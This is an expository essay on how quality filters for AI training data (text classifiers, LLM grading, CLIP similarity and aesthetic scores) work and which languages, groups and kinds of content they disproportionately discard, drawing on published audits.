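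The researchers conclude that the GPT-3 filter reinforces an ideology in which text by wealthy, urban and educated authors is more valuable. This conclusion combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that the developers treated edited, published and popular text as the model of good language. The GPT-3 paper supports this directly, since it calls the chosen sources "high-quality reference corpora" without arguing that they are. Many people share this belief about language, and it ranks some kinds of writing above others, so it fits the definition of an ideology well.

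The second claim is about social groups. Nothing suggests that the developers held a view about home values or rural counties. The regression shows a modest association between such features and the scores, which could follow from the first belief without anyone intending it. So it is more accurate to say that the filter has unequal effects than that its developers valued wealthy writers more, though the result is the same for a student whose article is discarded.

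### Web pages by topic, occupation and region

The school study covered one genre and one filter. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) examined a much wider range of both. They collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, on which people or organisations describe themselves, and took one other random page from each. They used software to extract each site's topic and location, along with the occupations and other roles that individuals mentioned. They ran ten filters on the random pages. Four were classifiers like GPT-3's with different reference corpora, one measured how well a model trained on Wikipedia could predict a page, one was a set of rules about features such as length and repetition, and four identified English.

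For most filters, the researchers simulated a strict version that keeps only the top-scoring 10% of pages and a lenient version that removes only the bottom 10%. If a filter treated a group like everyone else, the strict version would keep 10% of that group's pages and the lenient version would remove 10%.

| Reference corpus | Highest rates of keeping, strict filter | Highest rates of removal, lenient filter |
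|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, books and popular links (GPT-3 replica) | News and media sites, 27%; correspondents, 38% | Sites about homes, 21%; home inspectors, 33% |
| Popular links only | News and media sites, 32%; game developers, 43% | Real estate sites, 20%; home inspectors, 31% |
| Wikipedia only | Research and university sites, 26%; laureates, 35% | Cleaning services, 22%; wedding planners, 21% |

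The classifiers thus acted largely as topic filters, and the topics they favoured depended on the reference corpus. A classifier that used only popular links as its reference favoured pages by software engineers, while one that used only Wikipedia favoured pages by sopranos and conductors. The topic rankings also depended on the method of comparison. A classifier and the prediction model both used Wikipedia as their reference, but their rankings had a correlation of only 0.38. Developers who agree on the best example of good text can therefore still end up with different pages.

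The results only partly fit the critics' expectations. All five model-based quality filters gave slightly lower scores to pages by people in less prestigious occupations. The researchers had also expected organisations to score higher than individuals, since organisations can afford editors, but individuals scored higher. They found no significant relationship between a country's scores and its gross domestic product.

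Several filters gave low scores to pages from Asia. One language-identification tool was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Topic explains part of this gap, since 29% of the Eastern Asian sites belonged to a low-scoring group about industrial products and equipment. But for the tools that identify English, the gap remained after the researchers controlled for topic and length. Some of these tools misread foreign names as evidence of another language, and some of the pages were bilingual.

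The study shares a limit with the school audit. The researchers did not compare pages of equal merit, so their results show which groups lose pages but not how many of those pages were worth keeping. A home inspector's page, for example, may score low because it is a list of services and phone numbers that would teach a model little. The researchers also tested each filter separately, but developers apply several in sequence.

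### Asking a language model to grade pages

Many developers have since moved away from Wikipedia and books as the standard. One newer method is to describe good text in words and have a language model grade pages against the description. The developers of FineWeb-Edu, a widely used dataset from the AI company Hugging Face, took this approach. As *The FineWeb Datasets* explains, they had Meta's Llama 3 model grade 460,000 web pages for their educational value in teaching children up to "grade school" level. The prompt awards up to five points, one at a time:

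| Point | What the page must offer |
|---|---|
| First | Some basic information on an educational topic, even if advertisements surround it |
| Second | Some educational material, though it may be superficial or poorly organised |
| Third | Coherent material that suits teaching and introduces key ideas from school curricula |
| Fourth | Something like a textbook chapter, in a clear and consistent style, with little irrelevant content |
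| Fifth | Outstanding teaching material that is thorough, easy to follow and not too advanced |

Grading the whole dataset this way would have been too expensive, so the team trained a much smaller model to predict Llama's grades. They rounded its predictions to whole numbers and kept pages graded 3 or higher. This left 1.3 trillion of the original 15 trillion tokens, or about 9%. They chose this threshold because it gave the best balance between performance on knowledge tests and on other benchmarks.

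The values behind this filter are much easier to see than those behind GPT-3's, because anyone can read the prompt and disagree with it. The prompt refers to grade school, for instance, to stop Llama from favouring highly technical pages such as abstracts of research papers. The bakery's recipe might earn a point or two for basic information, but it would probably fail, because bread is not a key concept in most curricula.

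A stated criterion also seems to make grading more consistent. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) reports that in preliminary tests, language models graded inconsistently when asked about a document's overall quality. The paper attributes this to the concept of quality, which it calls "inherently ambiguous without further specification". The dataset's developers asked about educational value, science content and toxicity instead.

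But a classifier may not measure what its prompt describes. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep every fact and add none. They scored both versions with the FineWeb-Edu classifier and two similar ones from Nvidia. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the Nvidia scores rose by more. Depending on the classifier, between 5% and just over 7% of the pages scored 2 or less in the original and reached the threshold of 3 once rewritten. One customer's review of a chocolate-flavoured tea went from 0.52 to 2.76, which FineWeb-Edu's procedure would round up to a pass.

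Part of this effect follows from the prompt, which explicitly rewards coherence and a clear style. A rewritten page may also be easier to learn from, but it is hard to see how the tea review became more useful in a classroom. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz traced some of the problem to the grading itself. Master's students who applied the same prompt to 100 documents graded them an average of 0.77 points lower than Llama did. But the researchers had picked documents whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the typical disagreement may be smaller.

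### Imitating answers to questions

The other main successor kept GPT-3's method but changed the reference corpus. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a text version of the DataComp competition, describes a classifier that scores pages based on their words and pairs of words. Its positive examples come from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic collection of instructions and responses for training chatbots, and from questions and their top-voted answers on the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five. To make the DCLM dataset, the developers kept the 10% of pages with the highest scores. The Olmo 3 classifier follows a similar approach.

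So the positive examples are mostly instructions and answers "rather than encyclopedic or book-style prose", as *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) puts it. The negative examples are random pages from RefinedWeb, a dataset that other developers had already cleaned. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) points out that RefinedWeb contains plenty of well-formed text and that labelling all of it low quality saved the cost of having people sort it.

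The FineWeb-Edu and DCLM filters reflect different ideas of quality, and models trained on the resulting datasets have different strengths. *SmolLM2* (2025), a paper on a small language model, compares test models trained on equal amounts of each dataset. The models trained on FineWeb-Edu did better on exam-style tests of knowledge, while those trained on DCLM did better on tests of everyday common sense. The developers combined the two datasets, taking 60% from FineWeb-Edu and 40% from DCLM.

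Changing the reference has not removed the unequal effects. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 open datasets for African American Language, a rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans speak. Their software gave this label to about 0.03% of the documents in FineWeb, 0.01% in DCLM and only 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu. FineWeb-Edu is a filtered version of FineWeb, so its classifier seems to have kept these documents at about a thirtieth of the rate at which it kept documents overall. They also tested 16 filters for language, toxicity or quality, and 13 gave lower scores to texts labelled as African American Language than to texts in the mainstream English of white Americans.

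These figures are less certain than they look, because the dialect was inferred by software developed for tweets. When native speakers checked a sample of the labelled documents from one dataset, they found features of the dialect in 45% of those that had only just qualified, but in just 23% of those the software was most confident about. Many of the others were lists of search terms and the names of rappers. The test of 16 filters used documents labelled with high confidence, so a large share of them may not have contained the dialect at all. This could also help to explain why two of the three exceptions were filters with Wikipedia in their reference corpus, which critics would have expected to do badly.

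A check by FineWeb-Edu's own developers is consistent with the main finding. A model trained on the unfiltered FineWeb predicted tweets in African American English better than a model trained on FineWeb-Edu did. It also better predicted posts from 4chan and Gab, two sites notorious for hate speech. The filter made the data less like all of these sources, although few people would consider those losses equally bad.

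### Discarding bad text or finding good text

Developers and critics have tended to assume that these classifiers work by finding pages that resemble the reference corpus. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues tested this assumption in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2026, first released in October 2025).

The researchers used five reference corpora to filter web text with varying strictness, then trained small language models on the filtered text. They measured each model's accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of grade-school science questions, and how well it predicted the text of the reference corpus. Stricter filtering generally improved accuracy on the questions. For most of the corpora, it improved prediction of the reference corpus only up to a point, after which prediction got worse. With two of them, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the reference corpus worse than a model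 trained on unfiltered text. If the filter worked by finding text similar to the reference corpus, stricter filtering should have improved this prediction too.

The explanation lies in what the classifier calculates. Let *H* be how common a kind of text is in the reference corpus and *L* how common it is in the raw dataset. An ideal classifier trained on equal amounts of each gives the score

*H* / (*H* + *L*)

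Suppose one kind of text makes up 8% of the reference corpus and 4% of the raw dataset. Its score is 8/(8 + 4), or 0.67. Another kind makes up 3% of the reference corpus and 0.5% of the raw dataset, so it scores 3/(3 + 0.5), or 0.86. The second kind is less common in the reference corpus but ranks higher because it is much rarer in the raw dataset. A page can therefore score well by being unlike most of the web, and a strict filter will underrepresent the parts of the reference corpus that look like ordinary web pages.

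Nait Saada and colleagues found this pattern when they split one reference corpus into ten parts by score. As filtering became stricter, models got steadily better at predicting the top-scoring part and much worse at predicting the bottom one. The top-scoring part was also closest to the test questions. They also built a reference corpus large enough to train on directly. A model trained on it answered 50.1% of the questions correctly, while a model trained on web pages selected by comparison with it reached 53.8%. They conclude that quality filtering is useful mainly because it removes bad data at scale.

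This weakens one part of the critics' case. If filtering does not make the selected pages resemble the reference corpus as a whole, then using Wikipedia and news as the reference does not necessarily produce a model trained almost entirely on imitations of them. A defender can add that nearly everybody wants to remove bad text.

The finding leaves the rest of the argument intact and in one respect strengthens it. The classifier gives a low score to any text that is much more common in the raw dataset than in the reference corpus, and it has no independent test of whether that text is bad. Keyword spam fits this description, but so does the interview with the graduating student, and a cleaning company's page or a post in dialect may fit it too. If the filters work by discarding text, the audits become more relevant, because they measured which groups lose pages.

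Nait Saada and colleagues also doubt that the scores measure quality in a general sense. They propose that one dataset is better than another if a model trained on the first outperforms a model trained on the second, even when both are tested on the second kind of data. This can happen because clean examples are easier to learn from. Cleaner datasets mostly passed this test against versions in which the researchers had scrambled some documents, but datasets ranked by a quality classifier did not pass. The researchers therefore regard such filters only as a way to bring training data closer to the tests developers use.

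The experiments used fairly small models, relied mainly on one benchmark, and never used GPT-3's exact mix of sources. They apply less directly to FineWeb-Edu, whose classifier predicts grades instead of comparing two collections. But they bear on how strict a filter should be. If most of the benefit comes from removing bad text, a lenient threshold should capture much of it and keep many pages with middling scores. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) had already shown that applying a GPT-3-style filter very strictly can make models worse at a range of tasks. On ARC-Easy, though, accuracy mostly kept rising as Nait Saada and colleagues discarded more text. A developer who wants a model to understand how teenagers talk therefore has reason to filter much less strictly than one who cares chiefly about science questions.

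## Quality as agreement between image and caption

A model learns more from a photograph of rye bread when the alt-text is "dark rye loaf on a board" than when it is a camera's file name. A developer can accept this without any view on what makes a good photograph, so agreement between image and text looks like one of the more neutral definitions of quality. The LAION and DataComp teams both measured this agreement with CLIP, a model from OpenAI.

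### How CLIP computes a score

CLIP consists of two neural networks called encoders. One turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other turns a text into a list of the same length. Both lists describe directions in the same space, so software can compare a picture with a sentence directly.

The comparison uses cosine similarity. Software multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the two lists' magnitudes (the square root of the sum of each list's squared entries):

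similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

Suppose the encoders produced lists of only three numbers, and the photograph of the loaf became (2, 1, 2). The table compares it with two possible alt-texts. All three lists have a magnitude of 3, so the last step is to divide by 9.

| Alt-text | List | Sum of products | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dark rye loaf on a board" | (1, 2, 2) | 2 + 2 + 4 = 8 | 0.89 |
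| "IMG_4032" | (2, 1, −2) | 4 + 1 − 4 = 1 | 0.11 |

Real CLIP lists have hundreds of entries, and real scores are much lower. About 70% of the pairs in the DataComp pool score below 0.243.

The encoders learn from batches of image-text pairs. For each image in a batch, the model has to pick out the right caption from all the captions present. If *s*₁ is the image's similarity to its own caption and *s*₂, *s*₃ and so on are its similarities to the others, the model gives the right caption the probability

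e^(*s*₁/τ) / (e^(*s*₁/τ) + e^(*s*₂/τ) + e^(*s*₃/τ) + …)

where τ is a number that controls how sharply the model separates close scores. With similarities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and τ = 0.1, the right caption gets a probability of 20.1 / 30.2, or 67%. Training adjusts both encoders to raise this figure, and does the same for each caption's choice among the images.

CLIP's training teaches it to rank captions for one image and images for one caption, but never directly compares how well two different pairs match. A filter with a single threshold relies on that comparison across billions of pairs. A score of 0.25 might be high for a crowded street scene and low for a product photo on a white background, so developers need experiments to find out whether a threshold works.

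### Training pairs that OpenAI never released

OpenAI trained CLIP on about 400 million pairs of images and English text. According to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, the company searched for pairs whose text matched one of roughly 500,000 queries and took up to 20,000 pairs per query, which works out to an average of about 800. OpenAI never released the pairs.

In *Who's in and who's out?*, Rachel Hong and colleagues suggest that a CLIP filter may favour image-caption pairs similar to those CLIP was trained on. If so, the CLIP score partly measures resemblance to a reference corpus, as the text classifiers' scores do, but nobody outside OpenAI can inspect CLIP's corpus. Hong and colleagues add that OpenAI's documentation placed any deployed use of CLIP out of scope. Other developers nevertheless used CLIP-filtered data to train Stable Diffusion and other image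 generators with tens of millions of users.

### The filtering step in LAION and DataComp

The minimum CLIP score was 0.3 for LAION-400M and 0.28 for LAION-2B, a later English dataset. The LAION-400M release includes the score for each image-caption pair, so users can apply a stricter threshold, but they cannot recover the pairs the team discarded.

DataComp's threshold of 0.243 is not directly comparable with these because the team used a larger version of CLIP. Gadre and colleagues chose to keep the top 30% of pairs after testing a range of values. Looser filters let in more mismatched pairs, while stricter ones left so few that training had to repeat each one many more times.

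They also applied the LAION-2B rule to their own pool, and it kept only about a tenth of the pairs. About 30% scored high enough, but the rule also requires English text, which removed about two thirds of those.

### An audit of 12.8 million pairs

Hong and colleagues carried out the most detailed audit of this step. They applied the 0.243 threshold to the smallest version of the DataComp pool, a random sample of 12.8 million pairs, and 3.84 million passed. They then compared pass rates between groups, inferring group membership from words, faces and web addresses.

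The table gives some of the pass rates. The figures marked "about" follow from other numbers in the paper.

| Group | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 30% |
| Text in English | 48% |
| Text in any other language | about 20% |
| Text that contains "woman" or "women" | 61% |
| Image with one face, which software labelled female | about 25% |
| Image with one face, which software labelled male | about 29% |

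The researchers searched the alt-texts for identity words such as "Christian", "Asian" and "gay", but left out "black" and "white", which mostly described clothes. Alt-texts with "homosexual", "lesbian", "transgender", "gay" or "bisexual" had much lower pass rates than those with other identity words. An earlier study had found a similar pattern in a text filter that used a blocklist. CLIP has no blocklist, and OpenAI did not train it to detect offensive language, so the similarity must have another explanation.

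Some of the other findings about words are weaker. "Asian" and words for Latino people had higher pass rates next to a word for women than next to a word for men, while "European" showed the reverse. The researchers connect this with sexualised stereotypes of Asian and Latina women, but they reported any combination that occurred at least ten times, and a rate based on only ten texts is unreliable.

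The researchers also looked for common words whose pass rates depended on the gender mentioned beside them. "Queen" and "girl" passed more often in texts about women, and "technology" and "career" in texts about men. These examples fit familiar stereotypes, but the list for men also includes "texas" and "comfortable". The researchers selected the 20 words with the widest gaps in each direction, which will turn up some gaps by chance.

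Pass rates varied widely by language and place. After English, the languages with the highest rates included Spanish, Dutch, French, Catalan, German and Portuguese. Among websites with national addresses, the highest rates were mainly for Western sites and the lowest mainly for non-Western ones. Locating the servers behind 770,000 pairs gave much the same result, although a site's server may be in a different country from its owner.

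Stock-photo sites had the highest pass rate, 20 percentage points above any other category of website. Among individual sites, online shops and Teachers Pay Teachers, a marketplace for lesson materials, also had very high rates. Pinterest and WordPress, where ordinary users post pictures, supply many image-caption pairs but were not among the sites with the highest rates. Popular American and British news sites did well too, though news and media sites as a whole had a below-average rate.

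A CLIP filter thus gives extra weight to pictures that people sell. Hong and colleagues note that in copyright disputes, the owners of such pictures could argue that developers' own filters treat their work as especially valuable.

### Exclusion amplification

Hong and colleagues use the term "exclusion amplification" for cases in which groups already scarce in the raw dataset also pass the filter at lower rates, and so become even scarcer. In their main example, they ran 100,000 images through Amazon Rekognition, a commercial face-analysis service, and studied the roughly 11,000 in which it found exactly one face. Images with a face labelled male outnumbered those with a face labelled female by 42.1% before filtering and by 63.9% after.

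The pass rates differed by only 3.8 percentage points. A small gap can have this effect because filtering multiplies the ratio between two groups by the ratio of their pass rates:

ratio after = ratio before × (male pass rate / female pass rate)

Filtering raised the ratio of images labelled male to images labelled female from 1.421 to 1.639, so the male pass rate must have been 1.153 times the female rate. Since the two rates differ by 3.8 percentage points, they were 28.6% for male images and 24.8% for female images. The table shows the effect per 10,000 images labelled female.

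| | Labelled female | Labelled male | Male surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw dataset | 10,000 | 14,210 | 42.1% |
| Pass rate | 24.8% | 28.6% | |
| Filtered dataset | 2,477 | 4,060 | 63.9% |

The change looks smaller as a share of all faces, with the female share falling from 41.3% to 37.9%. But a second filter with the same two pass rates would compound the effect, raising the surplus of male faces over female faces to about 89%.

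To check this result, the researchers relabelled the faces by comparing each one with photographs of 597 people who had stated their own gender and race. With these labels, the pass rates were 24.9% for 2,444 female faces and 27.6% for 3,070 male faces. The 2.7-point gap has a margin of error of about 2.3 points from sampling alone, so the check supports the direction of the result better than its size.

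Among faces that Rekognition judged to be under 20, female faces were more common and passed the filter more often. Among older faces, the same was true of male faces. This pattern still fits exclusion amplification, but the filter disadvantaged older women and younger men, not women in general.

The effect on language was stronger. English made up 35.5% of the alt-texts in the researchers' sample and had a pass rate of 48%, so it would make up about 57% of a filtered dataset that keeps 30% of the raw data. Languages that were more common in the raw dataset tended to have higher pass rates. Similarity to English probably matters as well. Dutch had one of the highest pass rates in the audit, although it accounts for only 1.2% of pages in a much larger collection of web data from Google, compared with 8.8% for Japanese.

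### Results that do not fit a simple story

CLIP filtering discarded Asian faces most often, followed by White, Latino and then Black faces. Images of Black men had a pass rate of 35%, compared with 30% for all pairs. The filter therefore did not simply favour dominant groups, since the comparison with the 597 photographs had assigned about two thirds of the faces to the White group.

This result is surprising partly because earlier studies had found racial bias in CLIP itself. One reported that CLIP misclassified images of Black people as non-human more often than images of other groups. However, the labels are uncertain. The method uses CLIP's own encoder to decide which faces are alike, so the labels reflect how CLIP groups faces, not how people describe themselves. In a test on 160 faces of known race, the method labeled 90.6% correctly overall but only 65% of the Latino women.

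The results for occupations were also unexpected, as alt-texts that mentioned better-paid or more prestigious jobs passed slightly less often. Lucy and colleagues had found that text filters gave slightly lower scores for people in less prestigious jobs. Hong and colleagues consider the effect they found too small to interpret.

Texts that contain "woman" or "women" passed 61% of the time, a higher rate than for English text as a whole, even though images with female faces passed less often than images with male ones. A text that names a visible person probably gives CLIP something to match, whatever the person's gender. Someone who looked only at words could therefore reach a different conclusion about how the filter treats women than someone who looked only at faces.

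Regional gaps shrank when the researchers compared only English text. Some non-Western countries then had high pass rates, although many still had low ones.

### What the audit can establish

Hong and colleagues caution that their labels are inferred from faces and alt-text. Face-analysis software makes more mistakes for some groups than for others, and the software they used sorted everyone into male or female. A word such as "Muslim" in an alt-text does not show that the person in the picture is Muslim.

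The researchers also do not claim that a group's identity caused its pass rate. Some groups' pictures may come from websites that write better alt-text, in which case even an unbiased filter would keep more of them. The researchers say that checking this across the whole pool would be infeasible. Alt-text does vary widely. A survey of the million most popular home pages found that 22.1% of images had none, and that 10.9% of images with alt-text had something useless such as "blank". Site owners also often write alt-text for search engines instead of for people who cannot see the picture.

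A direct test would keep the image the same and change one thing about the text. Nobody has done this for the identity words, but such a test exists for language.

### Translating the captions

In *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations*, Nguyen, Wallingford and colleagues (2024) machine-translated all the captions in 128 million image-caption pairs from the DataComp pool into English, then scored the pairs again. English captions made up about a third of the pool but most of the top-scoring pairs before translation. After translation, most of the top-scoring pairs had captions originally in other languages. The best selections before and after translation shared only about two thirds of their images.

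The images and the intended meanings had not changed, so many of the pairs had scored low because of their language. The experiment used a newer model that works like CLIP but was built for filtering. The training benefits described below also appeared with OpenAI's CLIP.

The original filter discarded pairs that were useful by its makers' own standard. Nguyen and colleagues trained models on both selections, and the model trained on the translated selection did better on ImageNet (32.9% against 31.6%) and on most of the other tests, even though the tests were in English. When the selections were the same size, the model trained on the translated one was 4.2 percentage points more accurate on average at recognising everyday objects from around the world, and 5.5 points more accurate for objects from Africa.

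When the researchers kept the original selection of images and only replaced the captions with translations, results got worse, probably because the translations added errors. *No Filter* (2024), a study of cultural diversity in image-text models, also warns that translating training data can remove cultural context.

The images in the non-English pairs also differed from those in the English pairs. From the image alone, a simple classifier could tell whether the caption had been in English with 67% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Nguyen and colleagues mention two subjects missing from the top-scoring English pairs: the kiji, Japan's national bird, and the yalı, a Turkish waterside house. Even photographs of stoves looked different. Filtering out a language for technical reasons therefore also removes some of what its speakers photograph.

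### Gaps that remain within English

CLIP's training in English cannot explain everything. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) compared three datasets of 5 billion image-caption pairs from Google's web data. The first was a random sample of English pairs, and the second was English pairs selected by CLIP score. They selected the third with a classifier they had trained on multilingual web data to recognise matching pairs. They then trained a model on each dataset for 30 billion examples.

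| Training data | Average error on 15 standard tests | Average error on 6 tests of cultural diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Random English pairs | 23.2% | 49.5% |
| English pairs selected by CLIP score | 22.1% | 55.0% |
| Pairs selected by the multilingual classifier | 23.4% | 61.8% |

The random pairs and the CLIP-selected pairs were all in English, yet the model trained on the random pairs did much better on cultural diversity. The difference must come from which English pairs CLIP selected. The multilingual classifier produced an even worse result, so replacing an English-trained filter with one trained on many languages does not necessarily solve the problem.

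The effects of CLIP filtering also worsened as training continued. After 1 billion examples, it lowered the error on standard tests by 3.4 percentage points and raised the error on cultural diversity tests by only 0.8. After 30 billion, the reduction had shrunk to 1.1 points and the increase had grown to 5.5. Most of that increase came from tests in which the model must identify the country or region where a photograph was taken. The error on recognising household objects and landmarks rose by only 1 to 2 points.

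One result favoured the CLIP filter. Wang and colleagues measured how often each model labelled random ImageNet pictures "Male" rather than "Female". The split was 31 points from even for the model trained on random English pairs, but only 14 points for the model trained on CLIP-filtered pairs. A filter can thus discard more female faces and still produce a model with less of this particular bias, so pass rates alone are not enough to predict how a trained model will behave.

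### Do filters "always encode ideology"?

Hong and colleagues claim that filters always encode an ideology, partly because discarding data requires a judgement of what is good. They give two other reasons. Developers speak of quality as if it were already in the data and only had to be found, which lets them present filtering as a passive step. The teams also chose their thresholds to improve results on tests that mostly measure object recognition and retrieval, without explaining why performance on those tests should matter more than fairness or privacy.

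These reasons would support the claim that the criterion is value-laden even if every group had the same pass rate. The audit's numbers could reflect the makers' beliefs about whose data is valuable, the limits of an English-trained tool, or differences in how people write captions. Each explanation predicts a somewhat different pattern.

The results fit the tool and the captions better than they fit a hierarchy of social groups. White faces and prestigious jobs did not do well, though they should have if the makers' beliefs about social groups drove the results. The audit and the translation experiment both found large gaps between languages that narrowed when everyone wrote in English, as one would expect from an English-trained tool. Stock-photo sites and online shops came out on top, which is consistent with differences in captioning, since their sales depend on customers finding pictures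 by searching for what they show.

The low pass rates for words such as "lesbian" and "transgender" remain unexplained. Such words often name something that a photograph does not show, so the image may contain little for CLIP to match. But the same is true of many words for religions, which passed more often. Some of the texts may be keyword lists from pornographic sites that earlier filters missed. CLIP may also have learned from its training pairs to associate these words with a narrow range of images. Someone would have to examine a sample of the rejected pairs to find out why they failed.

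Captioning practice is not a fully neutral explanation either, because the CLIP score tends to be higher for captions that describe what is visible. A baker might write "our Saturday loaf, the way my grandmother made it" under the photograph of the rye bread. This tells a visitor more than "dark rye loaf on a board", but it would probably score lower because the picture doesn't show most of what it describes. A developer who ranks the literal caption higher has decided that a model should learn to name visible objects. This is a sensible aim for an image-recognition model, but less obviously right for a model that should understand why people share photographs.

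Later filter designers made this preference explicit. Nguyen and colleagues used a filtering model trained on three collections that the model's makers considered high-quality, including one of 15 million images from the stock-photo company Shutterstock.

A narrower version of the ideology claim has better support. Scoring captions from the whole world with a model trained on English, and then calling the top scorers "high-quality", treats English as the normal case. This resembles a language ideology, even if nobody involved believes that English captions are better. The developers knew about the effect. Nguyen and colleagues point out that Gadre and colleagues had published evidence that English increasingly dominates among pairs with higher CLIP scores. They used the filter anyway because the resulting models did better on their tests. This was a judgement about which losses were acceptable,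 and it may have been reasonable for a competition with mostly English tests.

### Similar filters for speech

Developers of speech models also filter recordings by automatic scores. *Accent Vector* (2026), which describes a system that produces accented speech, kept only recordings that scored above 3.4 on DNSMOS, a model that predicts how listeners would rate the sound. Such predictors learn from the average ratings of many listeners. *MOS-Bias* (2026) tested another widely used predictor and found that its predictions were consistently closer to men's ratings than to women's. This predictor had received no information about gender, so the researchers concluded that the average itself was closer to men's judgements.

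Other speech filters check whether a recording and its transcript match, much as CLIP does for images and captions. *Granary* (2025), which describes a dataset in 25 European languages, removes recordings whose transcripts have unusually many or few characters for the length of the audio. The developers assume these recordings may contain noise, bad transcripts or "unusual speech patterns". Noise and bad transcripts are defects for almost any purpose, but people who stutter or speak very slowly also have unusual speech patterns, and may want speech recognition to work for them.

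Without pass rates for different groups of speakers, we can't tell whether speech filters also cause exclusion amplification. Audits of speech data have mostly examined other matters. *Queer inclusion in speech datasets* (2026), for instance, covers gender labels, recruitment and access.

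## Quality as visual appeal

A caption can accurately describe a photograph that is dark, crooked and dull. Developers of image generators want pictures that people enjoy looking at, so many also filter by aesthetic score, a model's prediction of how much people would like an image. Christoph Schuhmann, a German schoolteacher and the founder of LAION, released a widely used scoring model, the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, in 2022.

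### A rating from 1 to 10

The predictor estimates how people would answer if someone asked them how much they like an image on a scale from 1 to 10. Schuhmann (2022), in *LAION-AESTHETICS*, describes it as a simple linear model on top of CLIP. It takes the list of numbers that CLIP's image encoder produces, multiplies each number by a weight, and adds up the products and a constant:

score = (*w*₁ × *a*₁) + (*w*₂ × *a*₂) + … + *b*

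Training adjusts the weights until the scores come close to ratings people have already given. The scores don't depend on the alt-text, so a deliberately blurred photograph gets the same score whether or not its alt-text explains the blur.

Schuhmann scored the 2.37 billion pairs with English captions in LAION-5B, which had already passed a CLIP filter, and released subsets at several score thresholds.

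| Minimum score | Image-text pairs | Share of the English pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 1.2 billion | 51% |
| 5 | 600 million | 25% |
| 6 | 12 million | 0.5% |
| 6.5 | 625,000 | 0.03% |

The developers of Stable Diffusion trained its first version on the pairs that scored 5 or more. Researchers who want a smaller set of especially good images commonly use a threshold of 6.5. Most scores are near the middle of the scale, so small changes in the threshold have a large effect. Raising it from 5 to 6 discards 98% of the remaining pairs, and raising it from 6 to 6.5 discards 95% of those left.

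### Which captions reach 6.5

Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, audited the 1.2 billion pairs that scored at least 4.5. They searched the captions for identity words and compared how often each word appeared with how often it appeared among the pairs that scored 6.5 or more. Their measure was pointwise mutual information (PMI), which shows whether two things occur together more often than chance would predict:

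PMI = log₂ [ P(word and kept) / (P(word) × P(kept)) ]

Suppose a filter keeps 100 of 1,000 pairs. The word "woman" appears in 50 captions, and the filter keeps 10 of those pairs. We would expect 5 by chance, since the filter keeps a tenth of all pairs. The fraction is 0.01 / (0.05 × 0.1) = 2, and the PMI is 1. If another word appears in 40 captions and the filter keeps only one of those pairs, the fraction is 0.25 and the PMI is −2. A PMI of 0 means no association. The fraction is also the word's pass rate divided by the overall pass rate (20% / 10% for "woman"), so PMI compares pass rates on a logarithmic scale.

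"Woman" and "women" had the highest PMI of all the identity words, and they appeared in 15,706 captions at 6.5 or above, about 2.5% of that subset. Words for men and for LGBTQ+ people appeared less often than chance would predict. The subset contains 102 captions with "gay", 20 with "lesbian", 9 with "transgender" and none with "non-binary". Words for Hindus, Buddhists and Christians had higher PMI than words for Jews and Muslims, as did words for Asian and African people compared with words for European and Latino people.

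Some of these results are hard to interpret. "White" and the words for Latino people had the same PMI of −0.95, but the first figure is based on 9,617 high-scoring captions and the second on only 26. Many of the captions with "white" may not be about people, since *Who's in and who's out?* found that the word mostly described clothes. Taylor and colleagues add that captions often don't mention that someone is white. The audit also could not cover the half of the English pairs that scored below 4.5, so it would not show if a group lost most of its images there.

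### 177 museum pieces

Taylor and colleagues ran the predictor on 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art. Only 177 scored 6.5 or more. These were 72 oil paintings, 60 Japanese woodblock prints, 26 watercolours, 15 photographs, two drawings, a tempera painting and a piece of stained glass. Two Japanese printmakers, Hokusai and Hiroshige, made 55 of the 177.

No image from the departments of Egyptian, Islamic, Ancient West Asian, or African, Ancient American and Oceanian art scored 6.5 or higher. Taylor and colleagues see this as evidence of an "imperial gaze", a term from film studies for judging art by white, western tastes. But the departments also differ in medium, which could affect the scores.

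| Department | Images | Median score | Scored 6 or more | Scored 6.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 483 (21%) | 35 |
| Photographs | 6,685 | 5.40 | 548 (8%) | 15 |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 1,240 (4%) | 60 |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 4.72 | 12 (0.03%) | 1 |
| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 15 (0.11%) | 0 |
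| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 7 (0.02%) | 0 |

Greek and Roman art had the lowest median score of all 19 departments, though it should have done well if western taste drove the scores. European sculpture and decorative art scored almost the same as the art of Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania, and a smaller share of it scored 6 or higher than of Islamic art. These departments consist largely of three-dimensional objects, and photographs of vases and statues seem to score badly wherever the objects come from. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that higher scores for flat, figurative art may be part of the explanation.

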